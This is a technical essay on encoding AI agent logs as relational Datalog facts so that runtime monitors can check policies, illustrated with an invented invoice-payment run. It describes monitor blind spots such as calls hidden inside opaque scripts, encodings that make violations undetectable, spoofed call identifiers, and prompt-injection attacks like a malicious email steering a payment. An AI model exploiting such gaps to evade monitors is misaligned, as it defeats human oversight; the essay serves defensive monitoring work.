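# Encoding agent messages, tool calls and outputs as relational facts

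## Agent logs, facts and rules

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request to use a tool (read a mailbox, move money, run a script). The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes another request or a final answer. The program usually keeps a log of all this. Software can check the log against a rule such as "no payment without the user's consent", either after the run or just before a tool call takes effect.

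The raw log is nested text, but many rule engines work on tables, so someone has to choose the tables, their columns and what gets a row. Those choices determine which rules a policy author can write in two lines and which need extra code. They also make some rules impossible to write, because the tables leave out the information needed to tell a good run from a bad one.

### What a run leaves behind

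A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs from one agent run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of rule checkers for agents, defines the term in nearly the same way and notes that its monitors have access only to the trace, not to the model's internal reasoning.

Every message has a role, such as user, assistant or system. A tool call has a name and arguments, which the model writes in JSON, a text format for named fields, lists and nested objects. In OpenAI's format, described in *Function calling*, each call also has an identifier, which the tool's output repeats so that a reader of the log can match the two. Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces*, the documentation of a rule checker for agents, uses OpenAI's structure and divides events into messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The content of a message or tool output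 is either a plain string or a list of typed content parts, such as text blocks or images.

Small differences between formats can cause encoding errors. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, developers return tool results in a message whose role is "user". An encoder who treats every "user" message as the user's own words would record the text of an incoming email returned by a tool as something the user said, and perhaps as consent.

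A single model response, or turn, can contain several tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the interface doesn't prescribe an execution order, so the developer may run them one after another or all at once. The order of calls within a turn is therefore weak evidence of which ran first. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems record evidence, identifies the lack of a unified trace schema (a common format for agent logs) as a central open problem.

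### The invoice run

In an invented example, an employee at the publisher Harrow Books asks an agent to pay this morning's invoice from the printer Northwind Print and email the receipt to finance. The agent makes five tool calls.

| Turn | Call | Tool | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 | read_inbox | nothing | o1: Northwind's email, with a text part asking for 1,840 euros and an image part, the scanned invoice |
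| 1 | c2 | list_contacts | nothing | o2: staff addresses, and suppliers with their bank accounts |
| 2 | c3 | run_subagent | the scan and an instruction to check it | o3: a summary giving the amount and account on the scan |
| 4 | c4 | send_money | a payee and an amount, both nested objects | o4: a receipt |
| 5 | c5 | send_email | a list of two recipients, a subject, a short body and the receipt | o5: a confirmation |

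The third turn contains no call. The agent names the payee and the amount and asks whether to pay, and the employee answers "yes, go ahead". Call c3 starts a subagent, which has its own message history and returns only a summary to the main agent. The scan also shows a customer number, 7714, which is not in the email's text or the summary.

Here is the payment as the log holds it, slightly simplified:

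```json
{
  "id": "c4",
  "name": "send_money",
  "arguments": {
    "payee":  { "name": "Northwind Print", "account": "55-0192" },
    "amount": { "value": 1840, "currency": "EUR" }
  }
}
```

(In OpenAI's format the arguments arrive as one string of JSON, which the program has to parse a second time. Anthropic's format delivers them as an object.)

And here are some rows that an encoder might write for the payment, the email and the contact list:

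```
call(c4, send_money).
payee_name(c4, "Northwind Print").
payee_account(c4, "55-0192").
amount(c4, 1840, "EUR").
output_of(o4, c4).
call(c5, send_email).
recipient(c5, "finance@harrow.example").
recipient(c5, "ledger@harrow.example").
known_account("55-0192").
```

Each line is a fact, one row of a table, stated as true of the trace. The table is called a relation. For example, the relation `call` has two columns, the identifier of the call and the name of the tool. The schema is the list of all relations with their columns, and the encoding is the procedure that turns a trace into facts under that schema.

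*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a runtime monitor for agents that use third-party skills, uses a different schema. It reduces every call to an action, its arguments by name, a status (success or error) and a bounded observation of the output. It then writes one fact per field and one for each pair of events to record their order. This schema works with any tool and needs no special relation for payees, but a policy can test only as much of an output as the observation keeps.

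The last row, `known_account`, comes from the contact list, o2, and already contains a judgement about which source to trust. Northwind's email and the scan can also name bank accounts, but if the encoder wrote `known_account` rows for those, anyone who can send an email could add a trusted account.

### A rule over the run

Datalog is a language for deriving new facts from given ones. Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, the classic survey, describe it as a database query language based on logic programming. This rule catches a payment to an account that the contact list did not contain:

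```
violation(C) :-
    call(C, send_money), payee_account(C, A),
    not known_account(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Capital letters are variables, which stand for any value, while lower-case names and quoted strings are constants. The rule therefore means that call C is a violation if C is a call to send_money, C pays into account A, and A is not a known account.

To evaluate the rule, an engine joins `call` and `payee_account` by matching rows that have the same C. Here it finds one pair, with C = c4 and A = "55-0192". The email c5 is excluded because its tool is different. The engine then looks for "55-0192" in `known_account`, finds it, and derives nothing. If the agent had paid into 61-7740, the lookup would have failed and the engine would have added the fact `violation(c4)`.

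Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, a monitor that works this way on each candidate action, meaning a tool call that the agent has proposed but the system has not yet executed. When a monitor checks the rule above before the payment, the facts cover only what has happened so far. If it checks the rule over a finished trace, a lookup made after the payment also produces a `known_account` row, so the payment would pass unless the rule also compares positions.

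Some questions need recursion, a rule whose conclusion feeds back into its own conditions. The subagent in the invoice run could start another subagent, which could start a third, and nobody writing the policy knows how long the chain will be. Two lines cover any length:

```
under(S, A) :- started(A, S).
under(S, A) :- started(B, S), under(B, A).
```

S works under A if A started S, or if some B started S and B works under A. The engine applies both rules until they produce no new rows. In *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis*, the blogger joe-b-security uses two rules of the same form on a system of five agents, with about 20 nodes and 35 connections. Well over a hundred paths in that system lead from the entry point to sensitive data. The blogger was analyzing which agents could reach which data before anything had run, but the same rules work on traces without changes.

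### What a missing row means

The `not` in the payment rule relies on a convention that Reiter (1977) named the closed world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*, under which a fact counts as false if it can't be proved. The rule treats 61-7740 as unknown because no fact lists it as known. Under the open world assumption, which Reiter contrasted with this convention, a missing row wouldn't prove that anything is unknown, so the payment rule could never fire.

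Treating a missing fact as false is convenient for agent logs but a little risky. Li and colleagues state that concluding something did not happen is sound only if the record is complete. If a run made no network call, their facts contain none, and the run passes a check for banned network access. They assume that the collector records every tool call, but concede that it does not capture computation inside an opaque script. If such a script opened a network connection, the facts would still contain no network call, and the run would pass the same check.

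A missing fact can cause a false alarm or a missed violation, depending on whether the rule negates it. Suppose list_contacts returns only its first fifty entries and Northwind is the fifty-first. `known_account` then lacks a row, and the payment rule flags a legitimate payment. If a `recipient` row is missing instead, a rule that looks for outside addresses has nothing to match and misses the violation. When the log is incomplete, a policy with many negations will therefore mostly raise false alarms, while one with none will mostly miss violations, which is worse because people are wrongly reassured.

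When rules combine negation with recursion, no relation may depend on its own negation, directly or through other relations. This is because an engine has to finish computing a relation before it can rely on a row's absence from it. Negation restricted this way is usually called stratified negation, and Palumbo and colleagues use it.

### Why the columns hold only flat values

The payee in the JSON is an object with two fields, but none of the facts above contains an object. According to the lecture slides *Datalog+Built-In Preds*, Datalog allows no function symbols, and therefore no lists. Each column can hold only a variable or a single constant, so a row like `pays(c4, payee("Northwind Print", "55-0192"))` is not legal.

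The ban on nested terms guarantees that evaluation ends. If the facts and rules mention n different constants, a relation with k columns can hold at most n^k rows, so an engine that only adds rows must eventually run out of new ones. Nested terms remove this limit. For example, the rule "if X is an item, then the list containing X is an item" would produce a list, then a list containing that list, and would never stop.

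One way to work within the restriction is to break up nested data, as the rows for c4 do. This works for a single payee, but if c4 paid two suppliers at once, `payee_name` and `payee_account` would each hold two rows for c4, and the encoder would have to invent an identifier for each payee to show which name belonged to which account. Splitting the recipient list into two rows causes a milder problem. It loses the order of the addresses, because a relation is a set.

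The other way is to store the JSON as a single string and parse it with an external function, which is code that a rule calls during evaluation. FORGE's published policies do something similar when they call `tool_arg(a, "to")` inside a rule to get an email's recipient. External functions can also match patterns or query a classifier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which also translates traces into Datalog, gives the example of running a personal-data detector on a file and attaching the resulting probability to the fact that the file is sensitive.

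However, the engine treats the string as a single value with no internal structure. If two calls have identical arguments but list the fields in a different order, their strings are different constants, so a join on them fails. The guarantee of termination also weakens, because a function that returns new strings can keep supplying a recursive rule with values that were not in the original facts.

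### Eight violations

The invoice run can go wrong in many ways. These eight put different demands on an encoding:

1. The agent makes a payment without the user's prior approval of that payment.
2. The agent issues two state-changing calls in one turn.
3. Untrusted content influences an email that the agent sends.
4. An email's recipient list contains at least one address outside the firm.
5. The agent pays into an account that no lookup returned.
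6. An email discloses a confidential document.
7. The agent sends out text that it saw only in an image.
8. A subagent does something that the agent which started it may not do.

The run avoids most of these violations. The payment and the email fall in separate turns, both recipients work at Harrow, and the customer number stays on the scan. On a strict reading, though, the run breaks the rule against untrusted influence, even though the employee got exactly what she asked for, because Northwind's email was in the model's context when the agent wrote to finance.

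*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorts policies by how much of the trace they need. Action-local policies depend only on the current call. Relational history-dependent policies also need data from earlier in the trace, as with the payment to an unlisted account. Metric policies limit how far back an enabling event may be, which would apply to the payment only if the approval could expire. Content-semantic policies depend on the meaning of free text, such as whether an email paraphrases a confidential document without copying a line of it. According to the study, structural checking can't enforce these.

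A policy's class depends as much on the available data as on the rule. With a fixed list of Harrow's own domains, an outside recipient can be identified from the call alone, but the study classifies its own external-recipient policy as history-dependent because that policy uses data from earlier in the trace. The encoding matters too. If it reduces the employee's answer to a row such as `approved(user)`, then a run in which "yes, go ahead" answered the question about Northwind produces the same facts as a run in which it answered a question about lunch. This is a collision, and no rule over those facts can distinguish the two runs.

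## When an encoding makes a violation impossible to state

Two versions of the invoice run differ in what the agent asks in the third turn. In both, the employee answers "yes, go ahead", and the agent then pays Northwind 1,840 euros. The question is about that payment in version A and about 240 euros for a courier in version B. Suppose that under Harrow's policy a payment is approved only if the employee said yes to its payee and amount. Her opening request named no amount, so it doesn't count as approval. Version A is then compliant, and version B contains an unapproved payment.

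With the row `approved(user)` for the employee's answer, the two versions collide, because the encoder writes these facts for both:

```
call(c4, send_money).
payee_name(c4, "Northwind Print").
amount(c4, 1840, "EUR").
approved(user).
```

### The collision test

That no rule over these rows can catch B without also flagging A follows from four premises:

1. The checker's verdict depends only on the facts.
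2. Given the same facts, the checker returns the same verdict.
3. The encoding maps A and B to the same facts.
4. Under the policy, A is compliant and B is a violation.

A and B produce the same facts, and the checker reads only those facts, so it gives both the same verdict. If E is the encoding and r is the checker, then E(A) = E(B) implies r(E(A)) = r(E(B)). The policy requires different verdicts, so the checker either misses the violation in B or blocks the payment in A, which the employee approved.

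The argument applies to Datalog, temporal logic, a Python script and a language model that gets the facts as its prompt. Randomness doesn't help, because a checker that flags B nine times in ten also flags A nine times in ten.

You can test an encoding against a policy by taking a violating trace, changing it as little as possible until it complies, encoding both and comparing the rows. If the rows are identical, no rule over them can distinguish the violation from the compliant trace. If they differ, another pair you haven't tried may still produce identical rows.

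Whether merging two traces does harm depends on the policy. If the policy only requires payments to go to listed accounts, A and B both comply, and merging them does no harm. An encoding that never merged two different traces would have to preserve every detail, including punctuation.

The most generic encoding in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* has collisions of the harmful kind. In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes. The encoding turns this into two events, an approval and a destructive action, and keeps only the number of the run with each. Had the confirmation concerned a different record from the one the agent deleted, the two events would have been the same. (The study drops arguments only for its generic rules. Its rules about payees and recipients read them from the call.)

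Information can also be lost before encoding, for example inside opaque scripts, whose actions Li and colleagues can't record. One of their monitor's errors came from a policy that required an integrity check between a write and a deletion, both of which happened inside a script. If two different sequences of events leave the same log, any schema will encode them as the same facts.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance. A firm must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions, and the first step of its pipeline finds four. Later steps correct an address, merge a duplicate and dismiss a small discrepancy in floor area, each within its own authority. The step that decides on escalation then reads a count of one. If the earlier steps deleted the exceptions they resolved, this application leaves the same record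 as one that had a single exception from the start, which makes the violation, according to the paper, impossible to detect.

### Views that determine a query

In database theory, a view is a table that a query computes from a larger database. In *Views and Queries*, Segoufin and Vianu (2005) asked when a set of views V contains enough information to answer another query Q. They say V determines Q if V(D1) = V(D2) implies Q(D1) = Q(D2) for all databases D1 and D2. If the database is the full trace, V is the encoding and Q is the policy, then determinacy fails exactly when there is a collision, meaning two traces with the same encoding but different policy results.

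If V determines Q, some procedure can always recover Q's answer from the views. *Views and Queries* (Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, 2010), the extended version of the earlier paper, describes a crude one, which searches for any database that would produce these views and runs Q on it. All such databases give the same answer, so any of them will do. For an agent log, this would mean generating traces until one encodes to the given facts, then judging that trace, which would be impractical before each payment.

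A policy author wants a rewriting instead, meaning a query over the views that always returns Q's answer. Determinacy doesn't guarantee one in the language that defines V and Q. One of the counterexamples in the 2010 article is small enough to restate with email addresses. Suppose an encoder writes `addressed` for every address on an email and `cc` for those on the Cc line. It writes `to` for the To line only if the email has a Cc line, because otherwise every address is a To address anyway. The To addresses are then always recoverable. But compare two emails:

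| Email | Facts | To addresses |
|---|---|---|
| To finance and ledger | addressed(finance), addressed(ledger) | finance, ledger |
| To finance, Cc ledger | addressed(finance), addressed(ledger), cc(ledger), to(finance) | finance |

The second email has all the facts of the first plus two more, yet its answer is smaller. Datalog without negation can't produce this, because there an additional fact never removes a conclusion. So no negation-free program finds the To addresses, with or without recursion, even though the three tables and the question itself need only joins and "or". With negation it's easy:

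```
has_cc :- cc(Y).
to_line(X) :- to(X).
to_line(X) :- addressed(X), not has_cc.
```

The same thing can happen when the tables and the question use only joins. Suppose a schema records which pairs of events have a chain of three links between them and which have a chain of four, and a rule depends on chains of five. In an example that Nash and colleagues credit to Foto Afrati, the two tables determine the answer, but no join of them yields it. A condition that uses "every" does: x has a chain of five to y exactly if there is some z, four links after x, such that every event three links before z is also four links before y.

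To see why, take the event just after x on the chain to z. It is three links before z and therefore four links before y, so x is five links before y. For the other direction, let z be the last event before y on a chain of five links. Any event three links before z is then four links before y.

This wasn't obvious to specialists. Segoufin and Vianu had published a proof that joins always suffice if databases may be infinite, but the 2010 article withdraws it as false.

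Stratified negation, which FORGE has, handles both examples. But Nash and colleagues show that even Datalog with negation can't answer some first-order questions over tables built from joins and unions. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such tables determine the answer to a question, even when the question also uses only joins and unions. A designer therefore can't count on a tool to report, for any schema and policy, whether the schema keeps enough information to check the policy. The constructions in these proofs are contrived and seldom resemble an ordinary agent schema, but they show that a rule language may be unable to compute a verdict even when the tables determine it.

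### Three grades

A violation is *direct* under an encoding if a rule can state it by joining a fixed number of rows, possibly with a check that some row is missing. It *needs machinery* if the rule also requires recursion, counting or an external function. It is *lost* if a violating trace and a compliant one collide. The missing approval can fall into any of these grades, depending on what the encoder writes for the employee's answer:

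| Row for the answer | Grade | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| `approved("Northwind Print", 1840, "EUR")` | direct | join it with the payee and amount of c4 |
| `answer("Shall I pay Northwind Print 1,840 euros?", "yes, go ahead")` | needs machinery | call a function that extracts the payee and amount from the question |
| `approved(user)` | lost | nothing |

Even the best of these encodings has a gap when the agent pays the same invoice twice. A relation is a set, so two approvals with the same payee and amount become one row. A run with two payments and two approvals therefore has the same encoding as a run with two payments and one approval. A column for the message's identifier would distinguish the two runs, but the rule would then have to count the payments and approvals and compare the totals.

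Enforcing a limit on a total also requires a way to sum across rows. Kurady and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The sum also has to cover the right purchases. If the same buyer appears under two names and no fact connects them, the rule computes a separate total for each name, and both are under the limit.

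Plain Datalog can't do this arithmetic. Becker and Mackay, in *Relaxed Safeness in Datalog-Based Policies*, list regular expressions and the current time among the other things it lacks. Their solution treats each function as a relation whose rows an outside module supplies on request. Here is their rule for finding adults, with the names slightly changed:

```
adult(X) :-
    dob(X, D), cur_time(T),
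    subtr(T, D, R), gte(R, "18 years").
```

Only `dob`, the date of birth, is a stored table. Modules supply the current time, the subtraction and the comparison. No module could list every pair of numbers in which the first is at least as large as the second, so the earlier parts of the rule must fill in both numbers before the engine calls `gte`. To make sure evaluation ends, Becker and Mackay also ban recursive rules from using functions with infinitely many possible outputs.

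Recursion belongs in this grade even though Datalog has it built in. Some rule engines support only a fixed number of joins, so their rules can reach subagents only to a fixed depth.

### Constants are bare names

An outside address on an email looks like a direct violation, since the facts contain every recipient. But suppose the agent sends the receipt to finance and to a stranger:

```
recipient(c5, "finance@harrow.example").
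recipient(c5, "eve@elsewhere.example").
```

If these are the only rows that contain the addresses, swapping the two addresses throughout leaves the same set of facts. A rule that quotes neither address must therefore return both or neither. Nash and colleagues include this property, called genericity, in their definition of a query. Consistently renaming the constants renames them in the answer and changes nothing else, except that constants quoted in the query keep their meaning. A join can test whether two constants are the same, but it can't use the fact that one of them ends in "@harrow.example".

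The encoder can fix this by adding a row such as `domain("finance@harrow.example", "harrow.example")`. If there is also a list of Harrow's domains, a rule can then state the violation directly. Without the added row, the rule needs a string function to extract the domain from the address.

File paths have the same problem. Permission to read `/foo/` should cover `/foo/bar/baz/test.txt`, but if the paths are encoded as constants, nothing connects them. Becker and Mackay add a relation between a path and its parent folder. An outside module computes the parent of any given path, and recursion finds the folders above it. They advise against using the module to list a folder's contents, which may be very large.

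*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* compares two runs of a banking agent that makes the same three calls in each, to read the inbox, fetch past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier's account that the transaction lookup returned. In the attacked run, it goes to an account found only in a malicious email. According to the study, the final call alone can't distinguish the runs, even though the account numbers differ. Genericity also explains this, because a rule treats the two numbers as interchangeable names. Without the rows from the lookup, replacing one number with the other turns one call's facts into the other's.

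This suggests also checking whether two traces' facts match exactly or only after a consistent renaming of constants that don't appear in any rule. If they match only after renaming, joins and recursion can't tell the traces apart, but a function that inspects the constants or looks them up might. If they match exactly, a function that receives only those facts can't tell them apart either.

### Fetching what the facts omit

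External functions can do more than inspect strings. For example, one could query a staff directory to check whether an address belongs to an employee. The verdict would then no longer depend only on the encoded facts, but this approach often works.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested cases where the facts that make an action a violation are missing from what the agent can see. In one, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. One of the three files is a headcount document that only HR and managers may see, but neither its name nor the tool's output reveals this restriction. The benchmark has 60 violating cases and 60 safe ones with the same kinds of action. Wu and Gong ran five models on them and reviewed all 600 traces by hand. A checker limited to visible content caught about 40% of the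 violations and classified 68.8% of the traces correctly. Their own checker, Sentinel, which looks up files and recipients in a model of the organization, classified 93.0% correctly.

The comparison overstates Sentinel's advantage, because the content checker was a handful of patterns for things like prices and HR terms, and Sentinel's model covered every person and file in the benchmark. But even a perfect content classifier can't detect a restriction that never appears in the content.

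A function can look up missing details only if the facts include an identifier it can use. The benchmark's directory lists three people named John Chen: a current outside lawyer, a former one and an internal manager. A function can find the right one from an email address, but the display name alone matches all three, and the violation may again go undetected. Similarly, `approved(user)` doesn't identify the employee's message. If the row included the message's identifier, a function could open the log and read the question she was answering.

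But the verdict now depends on the state of other systems at the moment of the check. If HR lifts the restriction on Friday, a trace that failed on Thursday will pass. Re-checking an old run therefore requires a copy of the directory and file permissions as they were at the time of the run. Mistakes in those systems can also make the verdict wrong. Wu and Gong's proof that Sentinel makes no errors assumes that its model of the organization is complete and that its rules capture the policy exactly. In their experiments, Sentinel missed 37 violations, 24 of which they attribute to edge cases that the rules didn't cover.

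### Storing everything

Putting the whole log into one column, as in `run("...all the JSON...")`, passes the collision test for every policy that the log can decide, because different logs are different strings. But Datalog treats the string as a name with no internal structure. The facts of two runs differ only in that name, so a plain rule that doesn't quote an entire log must flag every run or none. All the real checking would move into the external function that parses the JSON, and Datalog would contribute almost nothing.

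The raw log is more useful as a backup beside the other tables. Kurady and colleagues propose keeping it and recomputing important quantities from it instead of trusting the pipeline's derived figures. In the insurance example, a checker could then find the original four exceptions if the earlier steps had marked them as resolved rather than deleting them. Storage and delay grow with the length of the log and the number of quantities recomputed. Recomputing can also introduce errors, such as counting one loss twice because it appears under two claim numbers.

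Some of these quantities involve judgement, such as whether an exception is material. Kurady and colleagues warn that if the checker and the pipeline use similar language models for these judgements, the checker may repeat the pipeline's mistake. Even a complete copy of the log omits any agent memory or retrieved text that was never recorded as an event, so two runs that differ only in that memory or text still get the same encoding.

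## Which events become facts and how they are identified

The log of the invoice run contains five calls, five outputs and seven messages. The messages are the employee's request (m1), the agent's first two turns (m2 and m3), its question (m4), her answer (m5) and its last two turns (m6 and m7). An encoder can put all seventeen events in one wide table or write a separate relation for each kind of event.

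### One table or several

In the wide table, every event fills the same six columns. Four of the rows look like this:

| Id | Kind | Role | Tool | Link | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5 | message | user | none | none | "yes, go ahead" |
| m6 | message | assistant | none | none | none |
| c4 | call | none | send_money | m6 | none |
| o4 | output | tool | none | c4 | the receipt |

The filler `none` is there because Datalog has no empty cells. Typed relations for the same events have these columns:

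```
message(Id, Role, Text)
call(Id, Tool)
in_message(Call, Message)
output(Id, Text)
output_of(Output, Call)
```

In both layouts, the arguments of a call go into further relations such as `payee_account`.

Suppose Harrow wants a list of payments that never got an output, because an agent that repeats such a payment may pay twice. Over the wide table, the rule is:

```
answered(C) :- event(_, output, _, _, C, _).
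open_payment(C) :-
    event(C, call, _, send_money, _, _), not answered(C).
```

Over the typed relations it is:

```
answered(C) :- output_of(_, C).
open_payment(C) :- call(C, send_money), not answered(C).
```

(An underscore marks a column that the rule ignores.)

A one-line rule for each relation converts the wide table into typed relations, for example `call(C, T) :- event(C, call, _, T, _, _)`, and similar rules convert them back. The choice of layout therefore causes no collisions as long as both layouts keep the same fields. It mostly affects which mistakes a policy author is likely to make.

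The wide table makes several mistakes easy. Its Link column identifies the message that contains a call in one row and the call that an output answers in another. Filler values also match each other, so a rule that joins events by their links will pair any two events that have none. And if a rule's author writes `tool_call` where the encoder wrote `call`, the rule never matches. Palumbo and colleagues describe similar failures in policies that a language model translated into Datalog, where a wrong assumption about a role or a field can produce a rule that never matches and raises no error. A misspelled relation name is easier to catch, at least in engines that require authors to declare their relations.

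The wide table, however, is better for rules that apply to every kind of event. One line can search all the text in a run for the customer number 7714. The typed version needs one line for messages and another for outputs, and if someone later adds a relation for the model's written reasoning, the existing rule won't search it.

Agent logs often come as wide records. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* documents a common log format whose "step" can hold a message, the calls made in it and their results. In the Go project's code for this format, a step has thirteen fields, ten of them optional. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends splitting such records so that the call and its output become two linked units. A monitor also needs this split, because a row with a column for the result can't be complete until the result arrives, and by then a payment call has already sent the money.

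### The Invariant data model

The data model of Invariant Labs has four main classes:

```
Message:     role, content, tool_calls
ToolCall:    id, type, function (name and arguments)
ToolOutput:  role, content, tool_call_id
Content:     type, then text or image_url
```

Each call is nested inside the assistant message that issued it, so c4 is inside m6. Rules can still refer to calls directly, because the condition `(call: ToolCall)` ranges over every call in the trace. A relational encoding allows the same with `call` rows, but it also needs `in_message` to record which message each call came from. Without that relation, the facts don't show that the agent issued c1 together with c2 but not with c5, so a rule against two state-changing calls in one turn can't be checked.

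The code defines ToolOutput as a kind of Message, but the comments on the rule syntax describe `(msg: Message)` as covering user, system and assistant messages. An encoder therefore has to choose whether tool outputs also get `message` rows. If they do, a rule that forbids bank account numbers in messages will fire on a contact list returned by a tool.

A message's role also doesn't identify who produced it. Palumbo and colleagues warn that simulators, wrappers and other agents may all emit messages with the same role. Their model assigns each event to the one entity that produced it, so the invoice run would have a row such as `produced_by(m5, employee)`.

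A ToolOutput does not contain the tool's name or a status. Only the optional field `tool_call_id` links it to the call.

### Matching outputs to calls

Some rules work without `tool_call_id`, the identifier that links an output to its call. Invariant Labs' *Tool Calls* includes a rule that checks any tool output for personal data, and the sample output for that rule has no identifier. Another rule applies only to outputs of the `read_website` tool. This rule needs the identifier, which its sample output includes, because the tool's name appears only on the call.

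In the invoice run, a missing identifier on o2 causes a false alarm about Northwind, because the encoder can't trace the accounts to list_contacts and so writes no `known_account` rows. If o1 lacks an identifier, a rule that treats everything from read_inbox as untrusted fails to detect the influence of Northwind's email.

c1 and c2 belong to the same turn, so their outputs can arrive in either order. An encoder that matches outputs to calls by position can therefore swap them. It would then record Northwind's email as the contact list, and any account named in the email would become a known account.

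The converter described in Arize's *Importing ATIF trajectories*, which loads these logs into a viewer for agent runs, doesn't guess. It treats a result as a tool response only if the result's call identifier matches a declared call, and keeps the rest as unattached observations. A policy can be equally strict in two lines:

```
matched(O) :- output_of(O, C), call(C, _).
untrusted(O) :- output(O, _), not matched(O).
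```

Another option is to copy details of the call onto the output. LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents, has a *ToolOutput* type that holds the tool, its input and an error flag along with the output. FORGE's policies use similar rows, such as `ToolResult(id, "read_file", args)`. Rules about a tool's outputs can then be written without a join to the call, but if two calls are identical, the copied details don't show which one produced a given output.

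Error events also need a link to their calls. LangChain provides one through *tool_call_id*, an optional field available since version 1.2. Without this link, a failed payment looks the same as one that is still running.

Reused identifiers cause different trouble. The examples in Invariant's documentation number their calls from "1", which is harmless within one short trace. But suppose a program restarts the numbering with every turn:

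```
call("1", list_contacts).
call("1", send_money).
output_of(o2, "1").
```

The contact list is now treated as the payment's output, so `open_payment` misses a payment that never returned. Two payments with the same identifier, payee and amount would also merge into one, as identical approvals do. An encoder can avoid these errors if it builds its own key from the run, the message and the call's position in the message, and keeps the original identifier in a separate column. It then has to match each output to the right call while the log's order is still available. Arize derives its identifiers from the session and document, and its converter rejects duplicates before upload.

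The third risk is an identifier that the model wrote. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links that the runtime emits from links that the agent reports about itself, and considers the latter the weakest. Suppose send_money had an argument for the approving message and the agent filled in "m5". A rule could confirm that m5 exists and that the employee wrote it, but the agent could also have cited m1, or m5 again for a second payment. Call identifiers carry the same risk if the program copies them from the model's text, because a malicious email could cause the model to reuse the identifier of a call that already has an approval. Any relation that grants permission should therefore use identifiers that the surrounding program assigned.

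### Proposed, denied, executed, failed, succeeded

The row `call(c4, send_money)` leaves open whether any money moved. The agent may only have proposed the payment. A monitor may have denied it, or the bank's software may have tried it and failed. Different rules need different stages:

| Stage | A rule that needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| proposed | No payment to an unlisted account | The monitor has nothing to check until the money has gone |
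| denied | Report an agent that keeps trying a forbidden tool | Refused attempts vanish or look like real ones |
| executed | Don't pay an invoice twice | A payment that timed out looks as if it never started |
| failed | A failed write does not lock the order | The agent can't correct a mistake and retry |
| succeeded | Pay only after an account check has passed | An attempted check counts as a passed one |

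The order lock comes from the policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for the retail part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Cancelling, returning or exchanging an order, or changing its items, locks it against further writes, but failed attempts do not. With separate stages, the rule is short:

```
locked(N) :- succeeded(W), locking_write(W), order(W, N).
violation(C) :-
    proposed(C), order_write(C), order(C, N), locked(N).
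```

If the first line used `call(W, _)` instead of `succeeded(W)`, a cancellation that the shop's system had rejected would lock the order. Worse, the candidate action already has a `call` row when the monitor checks it, so every locking write would lock the order against itself and the monitor would refuse it. (Even the correct version has to compare positions when it runs over a finished trace, or it will flag the write that created the lock.)

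When a payment times out, the log records that it was executed but not whether it succeeded or failed. A rule against paying twice should count it as paid, using `executed(C), not failed(C)`. A rule that requires an earlier check should use `succeeded`, because the check may not have finished.

Success can also mean more than running without an error. Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to drug-safety agents that must register before they query a database of drug labels. The registration tool can return normally without granting approval, so a policy that checked only a status column would let unapproved agents through. Their policy therefore looks for a confirmation in the tool's result.

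How easily an encoder can write these rows depends on the log. LlamaIndex's error flag gives `failed` directly. With Invariant's ToolOutput, a rule has to detect an error message in the text, and that needs an external function. An output doesn't prove that a tool ran. CloudWeGo's *Eino*, an agent framework, lets developers install a handler that answers calls to tools that don't exist, and FORGE returns an explanation to the agent when it denies a call. An encoder that wrote `executed` for every call with an output would get both cases wrong.

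Ordinary program logic can issue a tool call that no model proposed. ATIF allows for this with steps whose model-call count is zero. A policy about payments should cover these calls, but a policy about the model's decisions should exclude them.

Mixing up the stages of a tool call can change published results. AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in tool outputs, scores one of its attacks as successful as soon as the agent attempts the attacker's calls. In one configuration of FORGE, AgentDojo counted 43 successes in 4,745 attacked runs. In 33 of them, the monitor had blocked every one of the attacker's calls. The other ten involved no forbidden call, because they came from an attack that succeeds when the agent recommends the attacker's hotel in its final answer. A schema with rows only for tool calls would not record that answer.

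### Denied calls as events

Refusals often occur in the middle of a run. In the τ²-Bench experiments, FORGE denied 93 calls across 68 of the 600 airline trials and 153 calls across 131 of the 1,368 retail trials. The agents still completed the task in 52 of those 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 retail trials. They read the refusal and carried on, so it may have influenced their later actions.

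A schema that contains only successful calls omits refusals. A run in which the agent requests a payroll file, is refused and then emails finance therefore produces the same facts as a run in which it sends the same email without requesting the file. The schema also can't record any influence of the refusal on the email, because the payroll tool returned no output from which a link to the email could start.

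Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, gives denied calls a node type of their own. His Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) keeps a graph of the session with separate nodes for calls, returned data, fields of returned data and denied actions. A denied-action node stores the tool, the arguments and the reason for the refusal. ARM then draws an edge, labelled "counterfactual", from that node to the next tool call. If the email c5 followed a refusal, the facts might be:

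```
denied(d1, read_file, "payroll is restricted").
after_denial(c5, d1).
```

In the published pseudocode, ARM creates an ordinary call node before it evaluates a call, then adds a denied-action node if it refuses the call. A denied attempt therefore leaves two nodes, which the pseudocode does not connect with an edge. A relational encoding can use one identifier for both, with `call(d1, read_file)` beside the `denied` row, so that rules can find the arguments by joining on that identifier.

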